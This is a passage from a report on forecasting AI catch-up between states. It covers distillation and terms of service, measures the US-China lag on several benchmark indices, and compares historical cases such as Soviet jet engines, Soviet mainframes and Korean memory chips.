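# Forecasting how quickly states close AI capability gaps through legal technology transfer

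## What legal transfer is and what a catch-up forecast predicts

Technology transfer is the movement of technology, or the knowledge behind it, from one organisation or country to another. In artificial intelligence (AI), much of it runs from the country with the most capable systems to countries that trail, often by ordinary means. Engineers read foreign papers, companies pay to use foreign models, and students go abroad and sometimes come home. A catch-up forecast estimates how fast a trailing country will close the gap when it can learn in these ways as well as do its own research.

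The *frontier* is the highest AI capability that any developer has reached by a given date. The *leader* is the state whose developers hold the frontier, and a *follower* is a state whose developers trail it. Most of the data come from the United States and China, but the method works for any pair of states. The *public frontier* counts only released models. The distinction matters because a follower can buy access only to what the leader's companies sell, and outsiders know little about the models companies keep for internal use.

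### Making a frontier model, and copying from one

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (weights, or parameters) that a developer adjusts by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages. Workers collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing power but a lot of skilled labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer needs training compute (the computing power for all these stages), data, algorithms and engineering skill, and each can move between countries without the others.

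Finished models can also cross borders. Anyone may download and run an *open-weight model*, and its developer cannot recall it after release. With *paid access*, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells the outputs, usually through an interface that accepts requests from the customer's software.

Paid access makes *distillation* possible, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) describes a case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is cheap, but it cannot reproduce everything the teacher does. It also cannot directly advance the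 frontier, because it needs a teacher.

### Lawful, barred by contract, unlawful

In this report, *legal transfer* means the movement of technology or knowledge between states without breaking either state's laws. Downloading an open-weight model is an AI example. The détente of the 1970s is a non-AI example, and it shows that a legal transfer can be large and that the seller may come to regret it. Brendan Thomas-Noone recounts in Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions* that Washington and Moscow signed 11 agreements on scientific and technical cooperation between 1972 and 1974, which led to 250 working groups. American trade policy of the time encouraged sales of computing hardware and advanced machinery to the Soviet bloc. By 1982 the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was complaining that advanced ball-bearing machines had made Soviet missiles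 more accurate.

Other transfers break a private contract without necessarily breaking a law. OpenAI's business terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic lets customers train models such as sentiment classifiers on its models' outputs, but not models that compete with its own. A laboratory that pays for access and trains a rival model on the outputs breaks its contract, but AsiaOne reports that distillation itself is not illegal. Outside AI, a similar case would be a factory that buys a machine, agrees by contract not to take it apart, and then does so.

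Unlawful transfer includes smuggling restricted AI chips. Pearson (2026) reports in *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* that a committee of the US House of Representatives accuses China of organising this through "sophisticated smuggling networks". Outside AI, the Jamestown Foundation describes diversion, in which a buyer of sensitive goods lies about who the end user will be.

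*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang 2019), a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws the lines differently. It lists breach of contract as an illegal transfer, alongside espionage. It also adds a class of "extralegal" transfers through bodies such as talent-recruitment sites and professional associations. Outsiders seldom examine these transfers, so nobody can know whether a given transaction was lawful, and some cases will be hard to classify. Contract breaches still deserve their own category in a forecast, because a company can stop them immediately by closing an account, without waiting for prosecutors, who need a statute to act.

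Congress may yet legislate against foreign extraction of capabilities from closed American models. Two House members introduced a bill to do this in April, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, objects that the bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on violations of terms of service. If Congress passed it in that form, a foreign laboratory that breached a company's terms could face sanctions. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging it to. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the executive branch had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, over distillation.

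A developer can also break the law in how it gets access, even where the training is legal. The House committee alleges "industrial-scale fraud", and American officials told Chinese regulators in July that collecting outputs might in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. A forecaster should therefore record the legal status of each channel with a date.

### What "unmonitored" means

A transfer is *unmonitored* when the leader's government neither counts nor reviews it. For example, an engineer in Hangzhou can read a paper from California without leaving a record, whereas a company that exports a controlled chip has to apply for a licence. Hannas and Chang judged that the main practices behind AI transfer to China were not illegal, and that many of the transfers, "possibly most", were unmonitored and unknown outside China. In *Untangling the Web*, Imbrie and Fedasiuk (2020) argue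 that Western intelligence agencies understand and monitor many pathways poorly because those pathways are legal or extralegal.

Neither pair of researchers gives a figure for the volume of legal transfer. "Possibly most" is a 2019 judgment based on a survey of representative examples. It is a good reason to estimate the flow, but it doesn't help determine how large the estimate should be.

Even distillation, the channel that attracts the most attention, is hard to measure. Private companies do much of the monitoring. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about distillation attempts that violate their terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Reuters reporters pieced together the practice from more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements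 and government documents, and their sources disagreed about how much it mattered. A US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. The House bill would require the executive branch to make that assessment and update it annually for three years, so the government may begin to monitor part of this flow.

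Until then, the forecaster has to estimate the flow from indirect evidence and give a range. Leaving the flow out treats it as zero, which wrongly attributes all of the follower's progress to its own research and makes the follower look more independent than it is.

### Absorptive capacity and tacit knowledge

Access to knowledge does not guarantee that anyone can use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title phrase to mean a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who learned LISP as their first programming language.

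Firms acquire much of this capacity as a by-product of their own research and development, which on this account both produces new knowledge and makes other people's knowledge usable. In the extreme case, called "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, because it no longer recognises the signs that it should reinvest and because each missed period makes investing in the next one more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms, so applying the idea to states is an extrapolation, though a natural one, and a later section assesses the evidence for it. If it holds, a follower cannot rely on borrowing alone, since cutting its own research would also slow its learning from others.

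Some knowledge is also harder to transfer. *Codified knowledge* can be put in a document or file, such as a paper, a program or a set of weights. People acquire *tacit knowledge* only by practice or by working beside someone who has it. An example would be an engineer's sense of why a large training run is about to go wrong. Cohen and Levinthal observe that a firm's laboratories depend on detailed knowledge of routines, much of it tacit, and cite evidence of considerable delays before new technical staff are properly integrated. A firm that hires a rival's engineer therefore does not immediately gain everything the engineer could do at the rival.

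American officials were already worried about this in 1976, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for export controls on "design and manufacturing know-how" as well as on products. Tacit transfers are particularly hard to observe. CSET (2023) qualified tacit knowledge with "possibly" when it listed the ways China's talent programmes look abroad.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

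People who say that China is "six months behind", "3% behind", or "a year from catching up" may be describing the same situation. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes three quantities. The *capability gap* is the difference between leader and follower on some capability scale at one date. The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped advancing.

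Suppose the leader scores 100 on some index and has been gaining 2 points a month, while the follower scores 88, a level the leader passed six months ago. Suppose the follower is also gaining 2 points a month. Its *own research rate* (*a*), the speed at which it would advance without learning from the leader, is 0.4 points a month. It gains the other 1.6 points by learning from the leader. Its *diffusion rate* (δ), the share of the remaining gap that it closes this way each month, is about 13%, or 1.6 of the 12 points.

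| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Capability gap | 12 points |
| Calendar lag | 6 months |
| Catch-up time | about 12 months |

The catch-up time is twice the lag because learning slows as there is less left to learn. Six months after the leader stops, the follower is still 3.7 points short and gains only half a point a month from diffusion. By the end, it is advancing slowly on its own research. (A later section gives the formula.) An analyst who ignored diffusion and credited all 2 points to the follower's own research would have forecast a catch-up time of six months.

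The example's rates reproduce a scenario in which Gan pairs a six-month lag with a 12-month catch-up time. Both figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the catch-up time.

The same capability gap can also represent a long or short lag, depending on how fast the leader improves. Business Today (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, wrote that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. That lead equals more than five months of progress if the leader improves by 0.5% a month, but less than one month if it improves by 3% a month.

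### Two questions that sound alike

A catch-up forecast can predict when the follower will reach today's frontier, which is a fixed target, or when the lag will vanish, which requires catching a frontier that keeps moving. The two dates can be arbitrarily far apart.

If the leader in the example continues at 2 points a month, the gap stays at 12 points, so the follower keeps learning at full speed and reaches 100 in six months. By then the leader is at 112. The lag is still six months, and at these rates it never vanishes. Gan proves that, at constant rates, a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In this example, the follower could pass the leader only if the leader slowed to below 0.4 points a month. If the leader slowed only to 1 point a month, the gap would shrink towards 4.5 points, a fall of more than 60%, but the lag would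 settle at 4.5 months, a fall of only a quarter.

Oddly, this simple model implies that the follower reaches today's frontier sooner if the leader keeps advancing (six months) than if it stops (twelve months), because an advancing leader keeps producing things to learn from. This result depends on the assumption that learning is proportional to the gap, which is convenient but may be wrong. The model also simplifies by holding the follower's own research rate constant, whereas Gan's fuller model lets that rate grow with computing power and the follower's own capability.

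*America First* reaches a similar conclusion without algebra. If Chinese laboratories depend on American models for their progress, they may be racing to keep up but unable to take over should progress in public American models slow. The essay presents this as speculation and proposes a statistic that would help settle the question, the share of any new non-American model that derives from the public capabilities of American ones. That share is close to what a forecaster needs to separate a laboratory's own research from diffusion.

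A forecast should also specify which gap it covers. A RAND model of two competing economies tracks separate gaps in technology quality, deployment and hardware capacity, and a follower might close the gap in technology quality while the gap in hardware capacity stays large.

The forecaster first measures the present gap and lag and compares them with a *reference class*, the set of past cases that supplies a starting estimate. The forecaster then lists the legal channels through which the follower learns, giving a range for each channel that nobody monitors. The next step is to test the assumptions about how long methods stay secret and how much the follower can absorb, since the diffusion rate depends on both. Calculating a date is worthwhile only after these steps, and the last step is to check that date against what happens.

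## Measuring the present gap

The capability gap is the difference in test scores between two countries' best models at a given time, and the calendar lag is the time between the leading country reaching a score and the other country matching it. Estimates of China's lag behind the United States published in 2026 range from under two months to nine months. Part of that range reflects real change over the year. The rest comes from differences in the tests used, the rule for calling two models equal, and the day of measurement.

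### Putting models on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It can't distinguish between models that fail almost every task, or between models that all score near 100%, so no single benchmark stays useful for long. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which students answered which questions correctly.

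The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, applies the simplest version. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) gave each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty *b*, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), then equal e^(θ − *b*). A given difference in capability between two models therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI fitted θ and *b* to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

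The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the index also estimates a slope for each benchmark, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. A model can get a score without having taken every benchmark. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

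### From points to months

For each date, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and counts the time since the best American model last scored no higher than it, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. American developers made every frontier model in that period. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

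A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. By Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, the best Chinese model on 15 July was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6, and the same rule puts China 7.1 months behind. The next day Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September it was back up to 5.9 months because no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3. A figure from the week of a big release will nearly always look like a breakthrough, so an average over several months is a better starting point for a forecast.

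The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores are exactly right, its lag at release would be about five months at the low end and about three at the high end. Epoch also re-estimates the index as new results come in, which can change estimates of past gaps. On the September scores, the one-point rule puts DeepSeek-R1 about one month behind at its release in January 2025, compared with the four-month minimum that Epoch published earlier.

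Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models is a close substitute for a comparison of Chinese and American models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and late May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report for the same four-month figure.

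Those two figures, four months and 8 points, are inconsistent. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the frontier takes about 7 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12) to rise 8 points.

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for ties. Epoch recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the runs. An open model that is probably worse can pass that test. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month of the discrepancy comes from the frontier's uneven pace. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose at about 16.5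 points a year, and at that rate, gaining 8 points takes just under six months.

So four months is close to a lower bound, because it measures the time since the open models were last not clearly behind. Seven months is a central estimate that assumes steady progress. Combining Epoch's gap in points with its four-month lag would imply that the frontier moves 24 points a year, about 70% faster than it does. Dividing the gap in points by a growth rate is safer because it needs no tie rule. This converts Epoch's 90% interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, into a lag of six to nine months.

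The choice of index matters at least as much. On Epoch's index, the blogger scaling01 placed Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by comparing it with the American models just below and just above it, and 6.1 months behind by comparing trend lines. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same two methods gave about 1.5 and 2.9 months. The trend lines on that index show China overtaking in late 2027, while on Epoch's they never cross. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index for general capability because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which also doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each benchmark. Those are good reasons, though someone who cares mainly about everyday commercial usefulness might reasonably choose the Artificial Analysis index.

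### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months or three?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what a gap in points means in practice. It rated the model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, at 1,260, each with a margin of 28 points. On CAISI's scale 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so 460 points multiply them by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. (Tripling is a rounded figure. CAISI's later work equates 400 points with a factor of ten, which makes 460 points a factor of 14.)

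The effect on success rates depends on the task. Where DeepSeek's model succeeds half the time, a factor of 12.5 in the odds of success implies a 93% success rate for GPT-5.5. The implied rate is 58% where DeepSeek's model succeeds 10% of the time and 99% where it succeeds 90% of the time, so the gap is small on tasks that DeepSeek's model already does well. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one mathematics contest. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

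CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek estimated that it trailed the frontier by three to six months. By CAISI's reading, the benchmark results DeepSeek chose to publish would put the model level with others only about two months old.

Two of CAISI's nine current benchmarks, PortBench and a semi-private set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, were held-out tests, so developers could not have trained on the questions. DeepSeek's model did badly on both. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 46%, against 79% for GPT-5.5.

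Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, and CAISI belongs to the leader's government, which has a stake in the answer. CAISI had promised a full description of the test but had not yet published one. The weighting adds to the problem, because abstract reasoning carried a fifth of the total weight and the semi-private puzzles were the only test of it in the results table. CAISI also ran every model inside the same simple agent program, which may not suit them all equally. IT之家's *中国信通院12月大模型评测* (2026) reports that a Chinese state institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), found differences of up to 14.5 points when it ran one model in different agent programs.

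In CAISI's favour, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out errors in its setup. Epoch also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

The best check on the eight-month estimate is an index that CAISI does not control. Epoch scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2, just under GPT-5's 150, which puts it 6.5 months behind with the one-point tie rule and 8.5 months behind without it. Eight months therefore looks about right for this model, and secret tests do not explain it. But eight months is a poorer estimate of China's lag, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before DeepSeek's model, scored 151.0 on Epoch's index, only five months behind the American frontier.

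### Why "2.7% behind" means very little

Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, and the American model led by 39 points. A model that is *d* points ahead of another should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a 39-point lead means that users should prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

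The percentage comes from dividing the 39-point lead by a rating of nearly 1,500. It is meaningless because Elo ratings have no natural zero, so only the differences between them matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model would win exactly as often as before, but the American lead would shrink to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to about 8%.

The 39-point gap also reflects taste. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, warns that the votes show users' preferences, not absolute ability. In the week of 16 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 and Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model with 1,488, again a difference of 39. On the same board, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. If nine months of work at one company can leave the rating unchanged, a forecaster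 cannot use it to estimate how many months separate two countries.

Other percentages deserve the same suspicion. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June 2026, which was down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. A steady fall on one consistent measure would be evidence that the gap is narrowing, but it would not give the lag in time, because benchmark scores bunch together near the top of the scale.

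### Lags in different fields

A country's lag depends on what is measured. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and similar in cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Both figures may understate the lag, since an American model could have reached the same level before the one CAISI named. They are also not strictly comparable with the May result for DeepSeek, because the July results leave out abstract reasoning.

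Results on individual tests differ far more. GLM-5.2 solved 97.8% of the problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, within a percentage point of GPT-5.5, but scored 42% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had said its model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, models from April and May, but CAISI found that it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Kimi K3's lag is similarly uneven across tasks. It topped a public ranking for web-page design, ahead of every American model, so its lag there was zero. scaling01 reports that it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, in advanced mathematics. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested cyber skills.

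Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI supplied some of the missing evidence. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. On a second test, which required working attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the strongest American models gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any.

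The two institutes call these results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on the browser test. But CAISI found the same pattern in late 2025, when it tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. That model scored within a point of GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test and slightly ahead of it on the Stanford tournament problems, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a cyber benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74%.

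China's lag seems to be shortest on public tests with short, checkable answers, and longest in extended work with software and networks. A forecast about military cyber capability should therefore start from the cyber results, even though they are scarcer and noisier than the general index.

### A follower other than China

The same arithmetic works for France, where the main developer of frontier-style models is Mistral AI. The table shows the lags under Epoch's one-point rule, using its September 2026 scores, and again without the allowance for ties. Each lag is as of the day of release.

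| Model | State | Release | Score | Lag with tie rule (months) | Lag without it (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | China | June 2024 | 125.3 | 3.3 | 14.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | July 2024 | 127.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | France | May 2025 | 135.3 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | April 2026 | 142.5 | 12.9 | 16.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
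| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

In mid-2024 France was slightly ahead of China. By April 2026 France's best model matched OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, and its lag had grown to more than a year. French developers could read the same papers and download the same open models throughout, so legal access alone does not keep a follower close. However, this is the record of one company, Mistral, which may have chosen to sell cheaper, mid-sized models instead of pursuing the highest score.

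The first row shows why the gap in points is the only figure worth using when the frontier is hardly moving. American models gained only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Qwen2-72B was 0.9 points below GPT-4, so whether its lag was three months or 15 depends on whether 0.9 points count as a tie.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these measurements use models that outsiders could test, and Epoch notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The measured gap therefore tends to understate the true one.

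One case allows a rough estimate of how far a developer's internal models can be ahead of public ones. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April but made it available only to selected organisations. Using Anthropic's figures, scaling01 estimates that the model would score about 161 (range 158 to 166) on Epoch's index. The first generally released model to match that score was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. Anthropic's employees were therefore about two months ahead of the public frontier, assuming that the February version was as good as the one the company later described, which scaling01 says is uncertain.

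On 1 March 2026 the best public American model scored 156.2 and the best Chinese one 148.2, a gap of 8 points. Counting Mythos Preview, the gap was nearly 13. The calendar lag is harder to correct because it depends on when American laboratories first had a model at 148 internally, which nobody outside them knows. Chinese laboratories may hold models back too, but scaling01 suspects they do so for less time because they do less safety testing. If so, the true lag is longer than the public one by the difference between the two delays.

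The public gap is the right one for estimating the diffusion rate, because a follower can distil or study only what it can access. The internal frontier matters more for questions about national power, such as which government could first use a given capability, so the forecaster should add a margin to the public gap. Two months is a defensible first guess for that margin, though it is based on a single model.

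### The lag in late 2026

Both sides have advanced since Epoch's September scores, and China's own testers agree that the United States still leads. IT之家 reports that in CAICT's December 2026 round, which covered more than 30 models and agents, Claude Fable 5.2 came first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. MiniMax M4, in tenth place, was the only Chinese model in the top ten, though in science and mathematics it was on a par with leading foreign models such as Gemini 4 Carbon.

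Press estimates conflict. In October, China Daily reported the narrowest gap on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other causes.

Epoch's trend line, extended to early December, puts the frontier at about 169, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175. The line passed Kimi K3's score in February, so if no Chinese model has beaten Kimi K3 since July, the lag is now almost ten months. That estimate is probably too high, since Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax have all released new flagships. If one of those came as close to the frontier as Kimi K3 did on its first day, the lag is between four and five months. A forecaster starting in December 2026 could reasonably use six to eight months for general capability in public models,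 with outer limits of four and ten.

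## Choosing past cases to compare

A lag of six to eight months could vanish by 2028 or still exist in 2040. Some states that trailed a leader by several years caught up within a decade, while others stayed several years behind for the whole period measured. To get a starting estimate, a forecaster looks at how long past trailing states took to learn from a leader, and only then considers how AI differs. No past case matches AI well, but the historian Michael Gordin, at a seminar described in CSIS's *Tech-Politik*, argued that a poor match can still be useful. Seeing how little the early Soviet-American contest in science resembles the current one helps show what is new now.

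### Asking the same questions of every case

Forecasters can choose past cases that support what they already believe about China, such as Korean memory chips if they expect it to catch up or Soviet computers if they doubt it. The best protection against this is to answer the same questions about every case in writing before deciding which case deserves the most weight.

The forecaster first records the starting lag, which is the calendar lag at the time of the transfer, and then what was transferred. Engineers who receive a machine know that the design works and can take it apart. A licence adds drawings and the right to use them, and people bring tacit knowledge. It also matters whether the leader's government reviewed the transfers and how much research the follower was doing itself.

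The forecaster measures two periods, both starting at the first transfer or at the decision to exploit it. The first ends when the follower's own factories make the product. The second ends at parity, when the follower's best product equals the leader's best at that time. Matching the product the follower bought is much easier, so the forecaster also notes whether the frontier kept advancing.

The comparison should also include cases in which the follower has not reached parity. If a follower still trailed after 20 years, its time to parity was more than 20 years. Dropping such cases because they have no end date would make catching up look faster than it is.

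### Jet engines: a quick copy of one product

In 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy Rolls-Royce's Nene and Derwent jet engines and the right to manufacture them. The fullest account is in Hansard (1953), the record of debates in the British Parliament, where a junior minister, A. R. W. Low, gave the dates. By a British estimate, Britain was then about five years ahead. The Labour government refused to sell the manufacturing rights. It also withheld an export licence for the engines for some months on security grounds, but relented that autumn. According to the supply minister in Hansard (1948), Rolls-Royce received permission to sell ten Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947. With 30 Derwents, the total came to 55 engines. The government banned further exports in March 1948.

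By July 1948 the Soviets had a Nene-powered prototype of the MiG-15 fighter. By October 1949 the MiG-15 had reached Soviet squadrons, and Soviet factories were making an almost exact copy of the engine in quantity. Low put Britain's remaining lead in this type of engine at three years or less. Soviet engineers had therefore made progress in three years that had taken British engineers at least five.

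Soviet engineers copied the engines without drawings. The Nene was on Britain's "open list", so its makers could publish its performance, but the drawings, manufacturing data and know-how stayed secret. George Wigg, a Labour MP, told the House that the engineers he had consulted all agreed that the know-how was the real secret and that nobody could get it by buying an engine. He was partly right. Soviet engineers produced metric drawings fairly quickly, but they struggled to replace a heat-resistant nickel alloy, and the combustion chambers of their first Derwent copies cracked. They solved these problems in about three years and then improved the design. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1951), some of the engines from captured MiG-15s gave more thrust than the original.

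Two years is best treated as an upper limit on how much the sale reduced Britain's lead. Duncan Sandys, the Conservative supply minister, said in Hansard (1953) that it had cut the lead by about two years. That is the whole fall from five years to three, so he attributed none of it to progress Soviet engineers would have made anyway. His figure is probably too high, because they had captured German engines to work from and he was attacking a decision by his opponents. A former Labour minister claimed that government experts had thought the Russians could not learn anything new from the engines, but the Soviet copies make that hard to believe. Low also raised a good objection to the view that the Nene had not mattered, asking why the Soviets used it if they had something better.

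The frontier kept advancing. The Spectator (1953) reported that British manufacturers were abandoning engines of the Nene's type by May of that year. One of the first Soviet jet engines not derived from a German or British design also completed its tests in 1953.

Britain licensed and counted every engine it sold, so the sale was legal and closely monitored, but the Soviets had no licence to make copies. The case is evidence about how fast a capable follower can copy a finished product, but we can learn little from it about unmonitored flows of technology.

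### Soviet mainframes: a lag that stayed the same

At the end of 1967 the Soviet government decided to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360, which IBM had been shipping since 1965. Compatibility would let the Soviet bloc run the large stock of programs already written for IBM machines. The first of these computers, known in the West as the Ryad series, went into production in about 1972. By then IBM had been delivering System/370, the successor to System/360, for about a year. Ryad-2, the Soviet bloc's counterpart to System/370, arrived in about 1977 or 1978. The lag was around seven years for the first series and six or seven for the second, so the gap hardly changed over a decade of copying.

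Legal and illegal acquisition cannot be separated here. IBM's manuals circulated openly, and some Western computers went east under export licences. Others went without them, and *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, lists mainframes among the machines smuggled past the embargo run by CoCom, the Western committee on strategic exports. IBM's software was also copied without permission. The case therefore shows what a follower achieved with both legal and illegal sources, which makes the lack of progress more striking.

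There are two competing explanations. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, blame the Soviet system. Much of what the Soviets acquired was finished products, without the people and management that had produced them. Running a modern computing centre in 1985 took hardware, software and communications engineers, data analysts and technical managers, as well as suppliers and teachers to support them. Getting the equipment was almost trivial compared with finding and organising these people. Galeev and Sastry add that Soviet organisations often competed for the same equipment. For example, a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all sought the same IBM computer.

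Galeev and Sastry nevertheless conclude that CoCom worked, whereas Levin and colleagues found no substantial evidence that American controls had much effect. The best evidence for Levin and colleagues' view is that the gap did not close between 1969, when Washington relaxed its controls, and ten years later, when it tightened them again. This isn't a clean test, because some controls remained in place during that period. Levin and colleagues were also arguing against broad restrictions on China.

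The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Galeev and Sastry point out that the Soviets had very little access to American computer engineers and their knowledge. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, American engineers who moved to the Soviet Union, were rare exceptions. A forecaster can record that machines crossed the border but people mostly did not, without settling how much the embargo caused this.

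### Korean memory chips: a lag that shrank

Korean companies making dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data, also faced a frontier that kept moving. Each generation stored four times as much as the last, from 64K (about 64,000 bits) to 256K, 1M, 4M and 16M. A new generation usually arrived about every three years, according to the Computer History Museum.

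In February 1983 Lee Byung-chul, the head of Samsung, decided to make memory chips. Korean plants then did little more than assemble chips for other companies. According to *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics of the Korean Semiconductor Industry* (Kim 1997), Samsung licensed designs for 64K and 256K DRAMs from the American company Micron, and technology for other memory chips from Sharp of Japan. It also set up a subsidiary in Silicon Valley to develop products for the parent company to mass-produce. Samsung had a 64K chip ready in November 1983 and was selling it by September 1984.

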